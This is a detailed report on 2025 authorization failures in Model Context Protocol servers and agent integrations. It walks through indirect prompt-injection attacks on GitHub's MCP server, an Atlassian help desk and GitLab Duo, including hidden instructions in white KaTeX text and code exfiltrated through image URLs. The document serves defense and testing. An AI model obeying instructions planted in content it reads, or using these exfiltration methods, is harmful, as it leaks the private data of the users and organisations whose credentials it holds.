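# Authorization Failures Disclosed in Model Context Protocol Servers and Agent Integrations: The 2025 Cases and What They Teach Testers

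## How an agent comes to act with someone's permissions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to find and use tools and data from other software. It dates from late 2024, and a year later *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) described it as the de facto standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. An application that uses MCP can act as an agent, in which a language model works through a task by calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. Business systems restrict access, so the agent needs to use someone's credential.

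In 2025 several of these connections turned out to move data across an authorization boundary, the limit on what a person or program may read or change. At GitHub, which hosts software code, a public issue could expose the contents of private repositories. A server from Asana, which sells project-management software, gave one customer another's data. With the tooling of Supabase, a database host, text in a support ticket could steer an agent whose database role was exempt from the access rules. Knowing the steps of an ordinary request helps show where each of these went wrong.

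### One request, step by step

Suppose Priya runs the office of a small architecture firm. The firm keeps its files in an online project service, which also hosts a public comment page for each building. Priya has connected her AI assistant to the service and asks it which comments on the library project still need an answer.

The assistant application is the host. It runs an MCP client, the part of the application that connects to an MCP server. The server is the program that offers tools and carries out calls on the project service. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and for decisions about user authorization. Before Priya types anything, the client can ask the server for its list of tools and might receive three, which list comments, read a file and post a reply. Permissions can already affect this step, because the server may shorten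 the list according to the authorization the client presents. For example, it may leave out the reply tool for an account with read-only access.

Next the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case "list comments" and "library project". The model cannot send the call itself; the client sends it, so the application can first show Priya the call and let her refuse it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, and that clients "should" show the arguments before sending them, because arguments can leak data. In the specification, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so an application that never asks Priya to approve a call breaks no binding rule. This is a weakness, because Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the primary and often the only line of defence.

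The client then sends the call to the server. If the server is remote and uses authorization, every request carries an access token, a credential that lets its holder act on an account within stated limits, called scopes. A token with the scope `files:read`, for example, should not allow its holder to change a file. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the server to validate the token and confirm that the issuer meant it specifically for this server. The server returns error 401 if the token is missing or expired, and error 403 if its scope is too narrow. But authorization is optional in the protocol, as it already was in the June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), published around the time of the cases. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates with the client over standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment,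 which in practice often means a key that somebody stored there earlier. No token then arrives with the call, and the server has the same powers whatever prompted the request.

The server now needs a credential that the project service accepts. This credential is separate from the token that the client presented to the server, though the two are easily confused. It might be Priya's own, the firm's, or one that belongs to the server's operator and reaches every account on the service. The specification forbids the server from accepting tokens meant for another recipient or passing them along. It also requires "proper access controls" but lets the server's developers decide what those are.

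Those controls matter most where many customers share one system. Each customer organization is called a tenant, and Priya's firm is a tenant of the project service. A scope such as `comments:read` describes a kind of data but may not specify whose data it is, so code must still check that the caller belongs to the tenant that owns the requested record. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without authorization logic in the server as a common mistake. The protocol's July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a server that must remember something between calls hands out an identifier, which the model passes back later (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anyone who obtains or guesses the identifier can also send it, so the server should check on each call that it belongs to the caller.

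The outside system applies its own access rules to whatever credential it receives. If the server presents Priya's credential, the project service enforces Priya's rights. If the server presents the operator's credential, the service enforces the operator's rights, which may cover every tenant. Only the server's own code then prevents Priya from reaching another firm's files.

Finally the answer goes back through the client and enters the model's context, the body of text from which the model produces its next output. Clients should validate results before they hand them over, but nothing in the protocol compares the author of a comment with the powers of the tools that the model can call. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's next action as a sample from the model *f*:

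*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *Mₜ* )

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and *Mₜ* is the agent's stored memory. Priya's question is in *p*, and the comments, which strangers wrote, are now in *Tr*. Both are inputs to the same function and can change the next action. If that action is another tool call, the sequence starts again with the credential still in place.

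### Instructions that arrive with the data

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), explains that language models are useful because they follow instructions in text. However, they do not reliably rank those instructions by source, because everything ends up in a single sequence of tokens. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

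Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also depends on mixing trusted and untrusted text. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing output that embarrasses its vendor. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the vendor's problem. In indirect injection, the user has done nothing wrong and is often the one who loses data.

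Some instructions inside documents are legitimate. If Priya asks her assistant to carry out the tasks in her meeting notes, it should follow the instructions there. Siu and colleagues therefore count an event as indirect prompt injection only when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A filter that blocks every imperative sentence in a document would also block the tasks in Priya's notes.

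Whether a successful injection can steal data depends on what else the agent can do. Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Priya's assistant has all three, because it can read the firm's files, reads strangers' comments, and can post public replies. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The ability to send data out is harder to remove than it looks, since a tool that loads an image from a web address, or offers the user a link to click, can carry information to whoever runs that address. A user can also create the combination from tools that are harmless separately, in which case no single vendor can fix it. Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server had all three in one package.

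The trifecta describes when theft is possible. It does not predict what happens in a particular run, because the same model may follow instructions in a text one time and ignore them the next. It also doesn't cover a server that returns the wrong customer's records when nobody has planted instructions. An older idea is more useful for that case.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a directory named SYSX. People who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features customers used, and Tymshare gave it permission to write in SYSX so that it could update the statistics file there. The billing file was in the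 same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy looks for the faulty line of code and does not find one. Refusing names in other directories would block users who have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing SYSX would block somebody with proper access who might want output there, and the directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing the billing file by name would leave SYSX's other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. Similarly, a tool that reads whichever file the caller names can be harmless with a narrow token and become hazardous when somebody configures it with a broad one.

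Hardy argues that the failure occurred because the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user without rights to the billing file could then have given the compiler only the file's name, which would not have been enough to open it.

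Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the condition formally. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation on a resource, and Priv(*X*) is the set of privileges that *X* holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that

1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the requester lacks the privilege;
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy holds it;
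3. *U* sends a request to *D*;
4. as a consequence of that request, *D* executes (*o*, *r*).

In Hardy's story *o* is "write" and *r* is the billing file.

Taken literally, the four conditions also cover legitimate requests. A shopper cannot move money between banks, but a payment gateway can, and it does so because the shopper clicked a button. Gallo therefore asks what the requester had the right to *cause*. Here *C*₀ is the set of privileges behind the original request, including operations that the requester may bring about through others. The shopper's *C*₀ includes the payment, but the Tymshare user's did not include overwriting the billing file. The compiler's statistics are a separate matter because the compiler writes them on its own behalf, to a file that no user chose.

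With an agent, it is hard to decide who *U* is. Suppose a comment on the library page leads Priya's agent to open a file that she may read. If *U* is Priya, the first condition fails, so the definition does not cover the case. If *U* is the stranger who wrote the comment, and we count the comment as a request, all four conditions hold. Gallo also concludes that this is a failure, but for a different reason. A request selects only some of the user's privileges, so an agent asked to summarize a document has the authority to do that, but not to follow a hidden order to delete files or send secrets. This seems right to me as an explanation of what went wrong, but someone still has to work out which privileges a loosely worded English sentence selects, because Gallo's model takes that set as given.

 

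The Model Context Protocol's security guidance uses "confused deputy" mainly for one instance of Hardy's problem, a fault in the consent process. A server that connects many clients to one outside service uses the same client identity for all of them, so an attacker's client can gain access through consent the user gave earlier. This meaning is too narrow for the 2025 cases, which need Hardy's general definition.

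### Who wrote it, whose credential, who reads it

Suppose a contractor bidding for the job wrote one of the comments on the library page. Below an ordinary question about parking, the contractor added a note telling AI assistants that a helpful reply would mention the firm's budget ceiling. The agent reads the comment, opens the budget file with Priya's credential, and posts a reply that contains the figure.

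An auditor asks whether the agent exceeded its user's rights. Priya may list comments. She may read the budget file, and she may post replies on the firm's page. Every line of the log passes, and the contractor still has a number that he had no right to see, as does anyone else who opens the page. The auditor's question concerns Priya alone, and two other parties matter here. Three questions bring them in:

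- Who wrote the instruction? The contractor did.
- Whose credential carried it out? Priya's.
- Who can read the result? Anyone with a web browser.

If Priya had told the agent to publish the ceiling, the same calls with the same arguments might have been proper. Siu and colleagues' central claim is that whether an action is legitimate or a violation depends on whose instruction led to it and what purpose it serves.

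In another version of the example, nobody plants anything. Priya asks for her comments, and a fault in the server returns private comments from another architecture firm. Priya wrote the instruction, it ran under the operator's credential, and she received a result she should not have. The auditor's question gives the right answer here. It is a necessary check, but a system that passes it can still leak in the way the contractor's comment shows.

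Two of the questions correspond to properties in the framework of Siu and colleagues. "Source authorization" concerns where instructions come from, and "data isolation" concerns whether information stays within permission boundaries. The credential question goes back to Hardy. The framework's other two properties, whether the agent's objective and its individual actions serve the user's task, require a judgment about purpose. Credentials and audiences are easier to establish, because a good log records the credentials and the destination's access settings show the audience. Authorship is harder, because a log may contain dozens of texts that the model read before it made a call, with no record of which one prompted it. Siu and colleagues use an idealized function to identify that text and concede that a perfect version may not exist. Identifying it is much easier for a tester who planted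 the text, because the tester knows the author and can run the test again without it.

### What kind of disclosure it is

Public accounts of these failures come in three kinds, and they support different conclusions.

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, whose GitHub work Willison describes, got an agent to publish private information after its user had only asked it to look at the issues. A demonstration like this shows that an attack is possible with the model, client and settings the researchers used. Models vary from run to run, so one success doesn't show how often the attack would work. It also isn't evidence that an attacker has taken anyone's data.

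A vendor reporting real exposure, as Asana did, starts by telling customers that the wrong people could reach their data. The vendor has logs that outsiders lack, but it also has reasons to word its report carefully and may explain little about the mechanism. "Exposed" can mean that somebody read the records or only that somebody could have.

A software advisory identifies a flaw in particular versions of a product and usually names the version that fixes it. It is good evidence about the code, but it doesn't by itself show whether anyone exploited the flaw. Some failures may never receive an advisory, because when an agent follows a planted instruction using tools that all work as designed, there may be no defective version to name. Hardy similarly could find no defective line in the compiler.

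Demonstrations and breaches are easy to confuse. Gaire and colleagues list the Supabase case among "real-world incidents", although it became public as a researchers' demonstration, so a reader who counts breaches from such a list will count too many.

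## GitHub: one token for public and private repositories

A GitHub repository holds one project's files and their history. Anyone can view a public repository, and anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue there, a post that reports a bug or asks for a change. Only the owner and people the owner has given access can see a private repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work in both kinds with a single access token.

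On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published a demonstration of how a stranger could exploit this. They got an agent to copy private details about a repository's owner onto a public page. The attacker only had to open an issue, without logging in to any of the owner's accounts or systems.

### The demonstration, call by call

The researchers used a demonstration account, ukend0464, with a public repository named pacman that held a simple version of the game. The account also had several private repositories with personal projects and sensitive information about the user. The researchers connected it to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application through GitHub's MCP server and ran Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new.

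They then opened an issue in pacman, which anyone could have done. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, they praised the project, asked for more information about its author in the README and for a list of the author's other repositories, and claimed that the author did not care about privacy. The request was in visible text, so a maintainer who opened the issue would have seen it.

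The owner only asked Claude to look at the open issues, which was a harmless request. Claude read through them, found the planted one and followed the instructions in it.

| Call | Where | Did the owner's token allow it? | Who could see the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the open issues | pacman (public) | Yes | Anyone |
| Read the owner's other repositories | Private repositories | Yes | The owner and people the owner had admitted |
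| Write new README text and open a pull request | pacman (public) | Yes | Anyone |

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository's files, which an owner normally reviews before accepting. A pull request in a public repository is public as soon as it is created, so a review would have come too late to prevent the leak. This one disclosed information about the user's private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

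Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, although the researchers say that many users switch to "Always Allow". The researchers don't report how often the attack worked. When they write that their software discovers such flows "in the wild", they mean that it found the weakness in a released product, not that it found real victims. The data they published belonged to their own test user.

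### A harmful sequence of permitted calls

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call this a toxic agent flow, a malicious sequence of tool calls triggered by indirect prompt injection. They distinguish it from tool poisoning, an earlier attack on MCP in which the tool itself is compromised. In the pacman case, the owner could have inspected every tool and found nothing wrong.

The name is useful because it locates the harm in the sequence. A conventional permission check looks at one call at a time. If *aᵢ* is the *i*-th call and *T* is the token, the check passes the whole run when

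allow(*a*₁, *T*) ∧ allow(*a*₂, *T*) ∧ allow(*a*₃, *T*)

is true, which it was. The trouble is that *a*₃ published what *a*₂ had read, and no term in the expression compares those two calls.

A stranger wrote the instruction, the agent used the owner's token to carry it out, and anyone on the web could read the result. These facts answer the three questions from Priya's case. If we treat the stranger as the requester, all four of Gallo's conditions for a confused deputy hold.

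Changing any one of these answers would have prevented the leak. If the owner had written the instruction, the pull request would have been odd but legitimate self-promotion. If the token had covered only pacman, the second call would have failed. If the agent had put its summary in a private repository, the stranger would have learned nothing. Most of the controls below work by changing one of these answers.

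### Whose vulnerability it was

The disclosure announces a critical vulnerability "with the official GitHub MCP server" but later says that the server's code has no flaw, that the problem is architectural, and that GitHub alone cannot solve it by patching the server. The press mostly adopted the second description. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* observed that everything was "working as designed".

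The first description correctly identifies who was exposed. Anyone who used GitHub's server with a broad token had a real problem, and a general notice about agent architecture would have served them badly. GitHub also decided which tools a new installation offered. Its server can check whether a repository is private and whether an issue's author has permission to change the code, which a model cannot reliably determine from the issue's text. The server is therefore a sensible place for checks that depend on those facts. GitHub later added such a check, so even if it cannot solve the problem alone, it can do something about it.

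The second description is right about the code, because it's hard to name a line that GitHub should have corrected. A server that refused to read private repositories or to open pull requests would be useless to many of the people who install it. One that refused only the combination of the two would block an owner who wanted a public page about all their projects. The server receives the calls without the whole conversation, so it cannot tell whether the owner or a stranger prompted the third call. The same pattern appeared elsewhere, including in GitLab's assistant Duo, which a later section covers.

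Invariant Labs had a commercial interest in the second description. It sold Guardrails and MCP-scan, which monitor an agent's calls from outside the server, where Invariant proposed fixing the problem. The diagnosis is still sound, and one of the fixes Invariant recommended, narrower access, requires neither product.

No software update removes the problem, so owners have to protect themselves through how they set up the agent. Willison wrote at the time that he did not know the best fix.

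### A token for chosen repositories

GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to particular repositories. In the online discussion of the disclosure, a commenter called losvedir argued that these tokens largely address the attack, and that anyone who gives a language model a credential should assume the model may do whatever the credential permits.

If the token covers only the pacman repository, the first call in the demonstration still succeeds and Claude reads the planted issue. Claude may even accept everything the issue says, but GitHub refuses when it tries to open a private repository. This control seems to me the best one because it doesn't depend on detecting malicious text or on how easily the model is fooled.

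An older "classic" token is much less precise. GitHub's (2026) documentation for server version 1.4.0 lists the same scope, `repo`, for reading a file, changing a file and merging a pull request. On a classic token, this scope covers every repository the account can reach, including private ones.

The server hides some tools depending on the token, which is easy to mistake for a stronger protection. According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, it hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover, but for fine-grained tokens it shows all the tools and leaves GitHub to refuse calls the token doesn't permit. A long list of tools therefore doesn't prove that a token is broad, and a tester has to try a call to find out what the token allows.

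GitHub's documentation advises users to grant minimum scopes and keep separate tokens for separate projects. This is inconvenient for someone who maintains ten repositories, who may need several tokens and have to switch between them. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner also object that such permissions are often too rigid for an agent's work. Even with a narrow token, the stranger can still get the agent to make unwanted changes to pacman.

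Even a public repository can have records that the public cannot see, such as alerts about passwords and keys found in its code. GitHub's server includes tools that fetch these alerts. These tools are off by default, but an owner who adds them should check the token's permissions as well as which repositories it covers.

### One repository per session

Invariant's own proposal leaves the token broad and restricts what the agent can do with it during a session. Once the agent has worked on one repository, the rule blocks any call that names another. Let *R* be the set of tools that act on repositories. The rule blocks a call *aⱼ* if there is an earlier call *aᵢ* such that

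*aᵢ*, *aⱼ* ∈ *R* and (ownerᵢ, repoᵢ) ≠ (ownerⱼ, repoⱼ).

In the demonstration, *a*₁ specifies the owner ukend0464 and the repository pacman. The next call specifies the same owner but a private repository. Because the owner and repository pairs differ, the rule stops the call before the agent reads anything private.

The rule also blocks a good deal of ordinary work. For example, it prevents an agent from tracing an application's crash to a bug in a library kept in a second repository. Contributors to other people's projects commonly work in a fork, a copy under their own account. Because the original and the fork have different owners, the rule also prevents an agent from reading an issue in the original and then fixing the code in the fork, even if both repositories are public and there is nothing to leak.

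The rule may also let some leaks through. It compares repository arguments, but in version 1.4.0 the tools that search code and search for repositories take a query and have no separate owner or repository argument. Suppose the agent reads an issue in pacman, searches for all of the owner's repositories, and opens a pull request in pacman that lists them. Only the first and last calls specify a repository, and both specify pacman. If the rule ignores searches, it allows this run, which publishes the names of private repositories, part of what the original attack did. The published example abbreviates the list of tools in *R*, so anyone who adopts the rule has to decide how to treat a call that doesn't specify a repository. The cautious choice would be to block such calls once the agent has read a public issue.

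The rule also depends on what counts as a session. GitHub (2026) announced that its server supports the version of MCP that removes protocol sessions, so the software that enforces the rule must keep its own record of which calls belong together. If the application carries notes from one conversation into the next, private text read on Monday could end up in a public pull request on Tuesday without breaking the rule on either day.

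A more exact rule would compare audiences. Write Readers(*x*) for the people who can read repository *x*. The rule would block a write to repository *d* if the agent had already read some repository *s* for which

Readers(*d*) ⊄ Readers(*s*),

meaning that at least one person who can read the destination cannot read the source. This stops the pacman attack at the third call, because the whole world can read pacman. It permits work across two public repositories, and it permits copying from a public one to a private one. It would still block an owner who deliberately publishes something from a private project, so that owner would need a way to approve the exception. It also requires the enforcing software to know who can read each repository, which the arguments of a call don't reveal.

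### Secret scanning and sanitization

After the disclosure, GitHub's first new feature directly relevant to leaks came in August 2025. GitHub's remote server, which it hosts, began scanning the inputs of tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, meaning credentials such as passwords, tokens and keys. If GitHub detects one, it blocks the call but lets the user choose to proceed anyway.

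This protection is worthwhile because a leaked key may give an attacker access to much more than the file that contained it. But it would have changed nothing in the pacman case, because a salary, a plan to emigrate and the name of a repository do not look like credentials. GitHub acknowledges in its announcement that the feature won't stop leaks of non-secret data. The word "secret" can mislead a buyer, since a company's unreleased product plan may be its most closely guarded document and still contain nothing that the scanner looks for.

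In December 2025 GitHub added content sanitization for issues and pull requests. Before the model receives the text, GitHub removes invisible Unicode characters, unsafe HTML, and text attached to code blocks but not displayed on GitHub's pages. Previously, an issue could look harmless to a maintainer but contain hidden instructions for the model.

Sanitization brings what the agent reads closer to what a person would see on the page. It does not check visible text for malicious instructions, so the planted issue in pacman, which was visible, would have passed through. Attackers do have to put their instructions where a maintainer may notice them and delete the issue, but this only helps if the maintainer deletes it before the agent reads it.

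### Lockdown mode

GitHub introduced lockdown mode in the same month. When a user turns it on, the server shows the agent content from a public repository only if the content's author has push access, meaning the right to change the repository's code directly. The stranger who wrote the pacman issue did not have push access.

The decision has a few more conditions. According to GitHub's *lockdown* (2026), the documentation of the code that makes it, content counts as safe if at least one of these is true:

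- a trusted bot created it;
- its author currently has push access;
- the repository is private;
- the person whose token the server is using created it.

If the agent asks for a single issue or pull request that an outsider wrote, the server returns an error. If it asks for the comments on an issue or the reviews of a pull request, the server leaves out those by outsiders and returns the rest.

Push access is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for trust. If a maintainer pastes a customer's e-mail into an issue, the server attributes the customer's words to the maintainer. Everything in a private repository also passes, including anything a contractor with read access writes there.

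GitHub's documented list of the tools that lockdown covers includes the tool that reads one issue but not `list_issues`, which returns many. GitHub's code shows that in early 2026 the query behind `list_issues` requested the full text of each issue. The documented list also omits the methods that fetch a pull request's changed files and its diff, the line-by-line record of the changes, although an outsider can write instructions there too. These omissions don't prove that the server passes the text along unfiltered, but they give a tester specific tools to check. `list_issues` is especially worth testing because the owner in the demonstration asked the agent to look at the open issues and did not name one.

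#### The contributions it removes

People who cannot push to a public project submit many of its bug reports, as well as feature requests, comments and first attempts at a fix. Lockdown mode hides all of these contributions from the agent. For this reason, DevClass called the filter an interesting but crude solution shortly after the disclosure, when it was only a proposal on the server's issue page.

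GitHub effectively concedes the point in its guide for automated workflows, which says that owners may switch lockdown off for workflows with suitable safety controls that sort incoming issues, plan work based on them or detect spam. These workflows all need to read what strangers write, and so does the pacman owner's request. If pacman had only one maintainer, lockdown mode would prevent the leak, but the agent would see almost nothing except the owner's own issues, which would defeat most of the purpose of the request.

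Lockdown therefore suits a maintainer who wants an agent to help with the team's own work in a public repository. If the agent is meant to deal with the public, the maintainer needs another control, most obviously a narrowly scoped token.

#### The faulty push-access check

Aikido (2026), a security company, reports that lockdown mode checked authorization incorrectly in server versions up to 1.0.2 and that version 1.0.3 fixed this. GitHub published 1.0.3 on 23 April 2026. According to Aikido, the server could wrongly determine whether an author had push access or whether a repository was private, so malicious users could bypass the filter. Aikido classes the flaw as high risk.

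The other evidence mostly points the opposite way. In the code before the fix, the server requested a list of the repository's collaborators who matched the author's name. It treated the author as having no push access unless the response listed them with sufficient permission, so an empty response led it to withhold the content.

Empty answers were common. In *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens*, a bug report, dsyme explains that some tokens lack permission to list collaborators, including those that GitHub Actions commonly gives its jobs. With these tokens the answer was empty whoever the author was, so lockdown mode hid maintainers' issues as well as strangers'. dsyme proposed using GitHub's REST interface for the lookup instead, and version 1.0.3 added a REST connection to the check. This suggests that 1.0.3 fixed the fault dsyme had found,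 although Aikido describes the danger as a bypass.

Aikido gives no example of a bypass, which makes its claim hard to assess. The old code does suggest one limited bypass. By default, the server cached its answers about authors for twenty minutes, and each new lookup in the same repository kept the record from expiring. A maintainer who lost push access might therefore have stayed trusted while the agent kept working in that repository. Aikido doesn't mention this, so it may have had something else in mind. Its range of affected versions also clearly starts too early, at 0.0.1. Lockdown mode did not yet exist at the time of the disclosure, when the latest version was 0.4.0.

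The repair did not make the check work for everyone. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports an August 2026 test of the repaired check on a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. One of the two issues came from an outsider and the other from someone the tester believed had push access. The server withheld both because GitHub would not let the tester's token look up either person's permissions. The article concludes that lockdown mode is for people protecting their own repositories and is unsuitable for reading other people's.

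Such a check fails more safely when it withholds too much, since that exposes nobody's data. But users may switch off a filter that hides a colleague's issue for no apparent reason, and so lose its protection. Upgrading to 1.0.3 is also not enough for anyone who runs the server for several users, because OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) records a separate flaw in lockdown mode that mixes up users' connections and was fixed in 1.1.2.

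### What a new installation gets

The server's default settings are fairly permissive. In version 1.4.0, released on 17 June 2026, the default tools cover repositories, issues, pull requests, users and the account's own context. With a broad token, an agent can use these tools to read a stranger's issue, open a private file and publish a pull request, so the default set still provides all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

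Sanitization and secret blocking are on by default, and GitHub now also applies secret blocking to private repositories covered by its paid Advanced Security product. Lockdown mode is off until the user turns it on. In Classmethod's test, a request without lockdown returned the outsider's issue in full.

Read-only mode is also off. It removes every tool that can change something on GitHub, even one the user has requested by name, and it would have prevented the pull request in the demonstration. But the private text would still have entered the model's context, and another connected tool might have sent it elsewhere. Read-only mode suits an owner who only wants a summary of the open issues.

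So the two automatic protections would not have stopped the pacman leak, and the owner has to choose the ones that could have.

### The check that would have exposed the failure

In May 2025, a tester who signed in as the owner and tried each tool separately would have found nothing wrong. The test has to include a second person and follow the data from the private repository to the public page.

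The test needs two GitHub accounts. The first owns a public repository and a private one, and connects the agent with the same kind of token that the product's real users have. In the private repository, the tester places a canary record, a unique item that the tester can recognize wherever it appears. An invented project name works better than a random string of digits, because an agent that summarizes a document will probably keep the name. The second account, which has no push access, opens an issue in the public repository asking for a README section about the owner's other projects.

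The tester then asks the agent, as the owner, to look at the open issues, without mentioning private repositories. Next, the tester opens the public repository in a logged-out browser and searches its issues, comments, branches and pull requests for the canary. If it is there, the boundary has failed. The tester also reads the log of tool calls. If the agent opened the private repository but published nothing, that is also a failure, because the owner never asked for the file and a later run may publish it.

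The tester should repeat the same request several times with the planted issue and several times without it. If the agent reads the private repository only when the issue is present, that is good evidence that the issue caused the read. With a token restricted to the public repository, GitHub should refuse the private read every time. With lockdown mode on, the planted text should not appear in any of the server's results. The tester should check this both when the agent opens the issue directly and when it lists all open issues.

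## Atlassian, Heroku, Neon and GitLab: outsiders' text handled with insiders' rights

The attacker in the GitHub demonstration wrote on a public page, but companies also invite outsiders to write to them in less public places. A customer fills in a support form, a partner asks for a feature, or a volunteer proposes a code change. The text arrives in a system where employees can read far more than the sender can.

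An employee who reads text from an outsider decides what to look up and what to send back. If an agent handles the text instead, it may follow the outsider's instructions using the employee's permissions.

In 2025 researchers reported attacks of this general kind on products from Atlassian, which sells software for planning work and customer support; GitLab, which hosts code; Heroku, which runs customers' applications; and Neon, which hosts databases. The Atlassian and GitLab disclosures are the best evidence of how the attack works, because they trace it from the planted text to the leaked data.

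### Atlassian: a support ticket that brings back internal data

Jira Service Management is Atlassian's help-desk product. A company's customers submit tickets through a web portal, and its staff answer them. Atlassian launched its MCP server in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* (2025). The server lets an employee ask an agent to summarize a ticket, classify it or draft a reply. The agent can also work in Confluence, where many companies keep internal documents.

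On 19 June 2025, three researchers at the security company Cato Networks published an attack on this setup. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe the following sequence:

1. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains instructions for an agent.
2. A support engineer uses Claude Sonnet with Atlassian's MCP server to process the ticket.
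3. The agent follows the instructions and collects internal data from Jira Service Management, which the engineer may see and the outsider may not.
4. The agent writes the data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

Only the engineer connects to the MCP server, and the data belongs to the engineer's own tenant. The attack therefore exposes a company's data to outsiders who write to it, but does not expose one Atlassian customer's data to another.

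A help desk is well suited to this attack because it accepts text from strangers and shows them the replies. Those two parts of the lethal trifecta are in place before anyone connects an agent, and the engineer's account adds the third, access to private data. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent had to publish the data publicly for the stranger to see it, but here it only has to reply to the stranger's message.

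#### What Cato ran and what it argued

Cato ran the four steps above and published a video of them. Its written account omits the number of attempts, which data came out, and whether the engineer had to approve the agent's calls, so readers can't tell from it how much a careful engineer would notice.

Waizel and colleagues also used a Google search to find companies with Atlassian service portals, and concluded that attackers could target many of them. Outsiders can probably submit tickets at those companies, but the search doesn't show whether any of them has connected an agent to the tickets, so we can't infer from it how many are vulnerable.

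A second attack in the same publication is hypothetical. An attacker takes over the e-mail account of a company's partner and submits a feature request with hidden instructions. When a product manager uses an agent to answer the request, the agent comments on every open Jira issue with a link to what looks like an internal document. The next day, a test engineer opens the link, which installs malware on the engineer's computer, and the attacker begins to move through the company's network.

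The first half of this is plausible, because the demonstration had already shown an agent writing to Jira on an outsider's instructions. The second half requires a browser flaw or another trick that the researchers don't specify, because opening a web page does not normally install malware. Their remark that the MCP prompt "handled everything" leaves out the stolen account, the click and the malicious page.

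The scenario does point to a harm that the demonstration lacks. The agent puts the outsider's link in front of employees, who have more reason to trust a comment on their own issue than a message from a stranger. This first stage can succeed without any confidential data leaving the company, so a tester who looks only for leaked records would miss it.

#### The response

Cato's publication mentions no reply or fix from Atlassian. On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) found it unclear whether Atlassian had fixed anything. In an undated note to customers, Atlassian warns that letting agents act for people through MCP carries inherent risks, including prompt injection. The warning is useful but isn't evidence of a fix. Later in 2025, when Cato Networks (2025) announced a live demonstration at the DefCamp security conference, it still described the attack as a proof of concept.

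The two proposed defenses differ in how much work they would interrupt. Cato suggests a rule in its own commercial product that blocks or raises an alert on remote tool calls that create, add or edit something. Blocking would stop both the demonstration and the partner scenario, but the agent could no longer answer tickets. Willison recommends that a person confirm any reply that a potential attacker could see. The agent could still write internal notes without confirmation, and the person would check replies before data could escape through them. This would not stop the partner scenario, in which the damaging comments go to employees.

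### GitLab Duo: source code in the address of an image

GitLab's assistant, Duo, runs on Anthropic's Claude and answers questions about code and proposed changes. Duo is part of GitLab, so an attacker could exploit it without an MCP server. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, describes an attack that the security firm reported to GitLab on 12 February.

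The researchers first looked for places where an outsider could leave instructions. They tried source code, commit messages (the notes programmers attach to changes), and the descriptions and comments on issues and merge requests (GitLab's equivalent of GitHub's pull requests). Duo followed instructions planted in all of these places because it used the whole context of the page when answering.

The researchers also hid the instructions from human readers. They used invisible Unicode characters, and they used KaTeX, a tool for displaying mathematics, to print white text on GitLab's white pages. A filter that removes invisible characters would not catch the white text, because it consists of ordinary characters.

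#### How the code got out

Duo worked with the permissions of the user who asked the question, so it could read private projects the user could read, including merge requests the user did not have open. The researchers got the code out through the way GitLab displayed Duo's answers.

GitLab's page displayed Duo's answers line by line as Duo produced them, converting each part to HTML before the structure of the whole answer was known. As a result, the browser could treat HTML inside an answer as part of the page. GitLab passed the answers through DOMPurify, a widely used library that strips dangerous HTML, but by default DOMPurify keeps image tags, which make the browser load a picture from a web address.

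In the demonstration, the researchers hid instructions in the source code of a merge request to a public project. A user then asked Duo an ordinary question about the file. Duo fetched code changes from a private iOS project, encoded them as text, and added the text to the URL of an image on the attacker's server. When the user's browser requested the image, it sent the encoded changes to the server, and the researchers decoded them.

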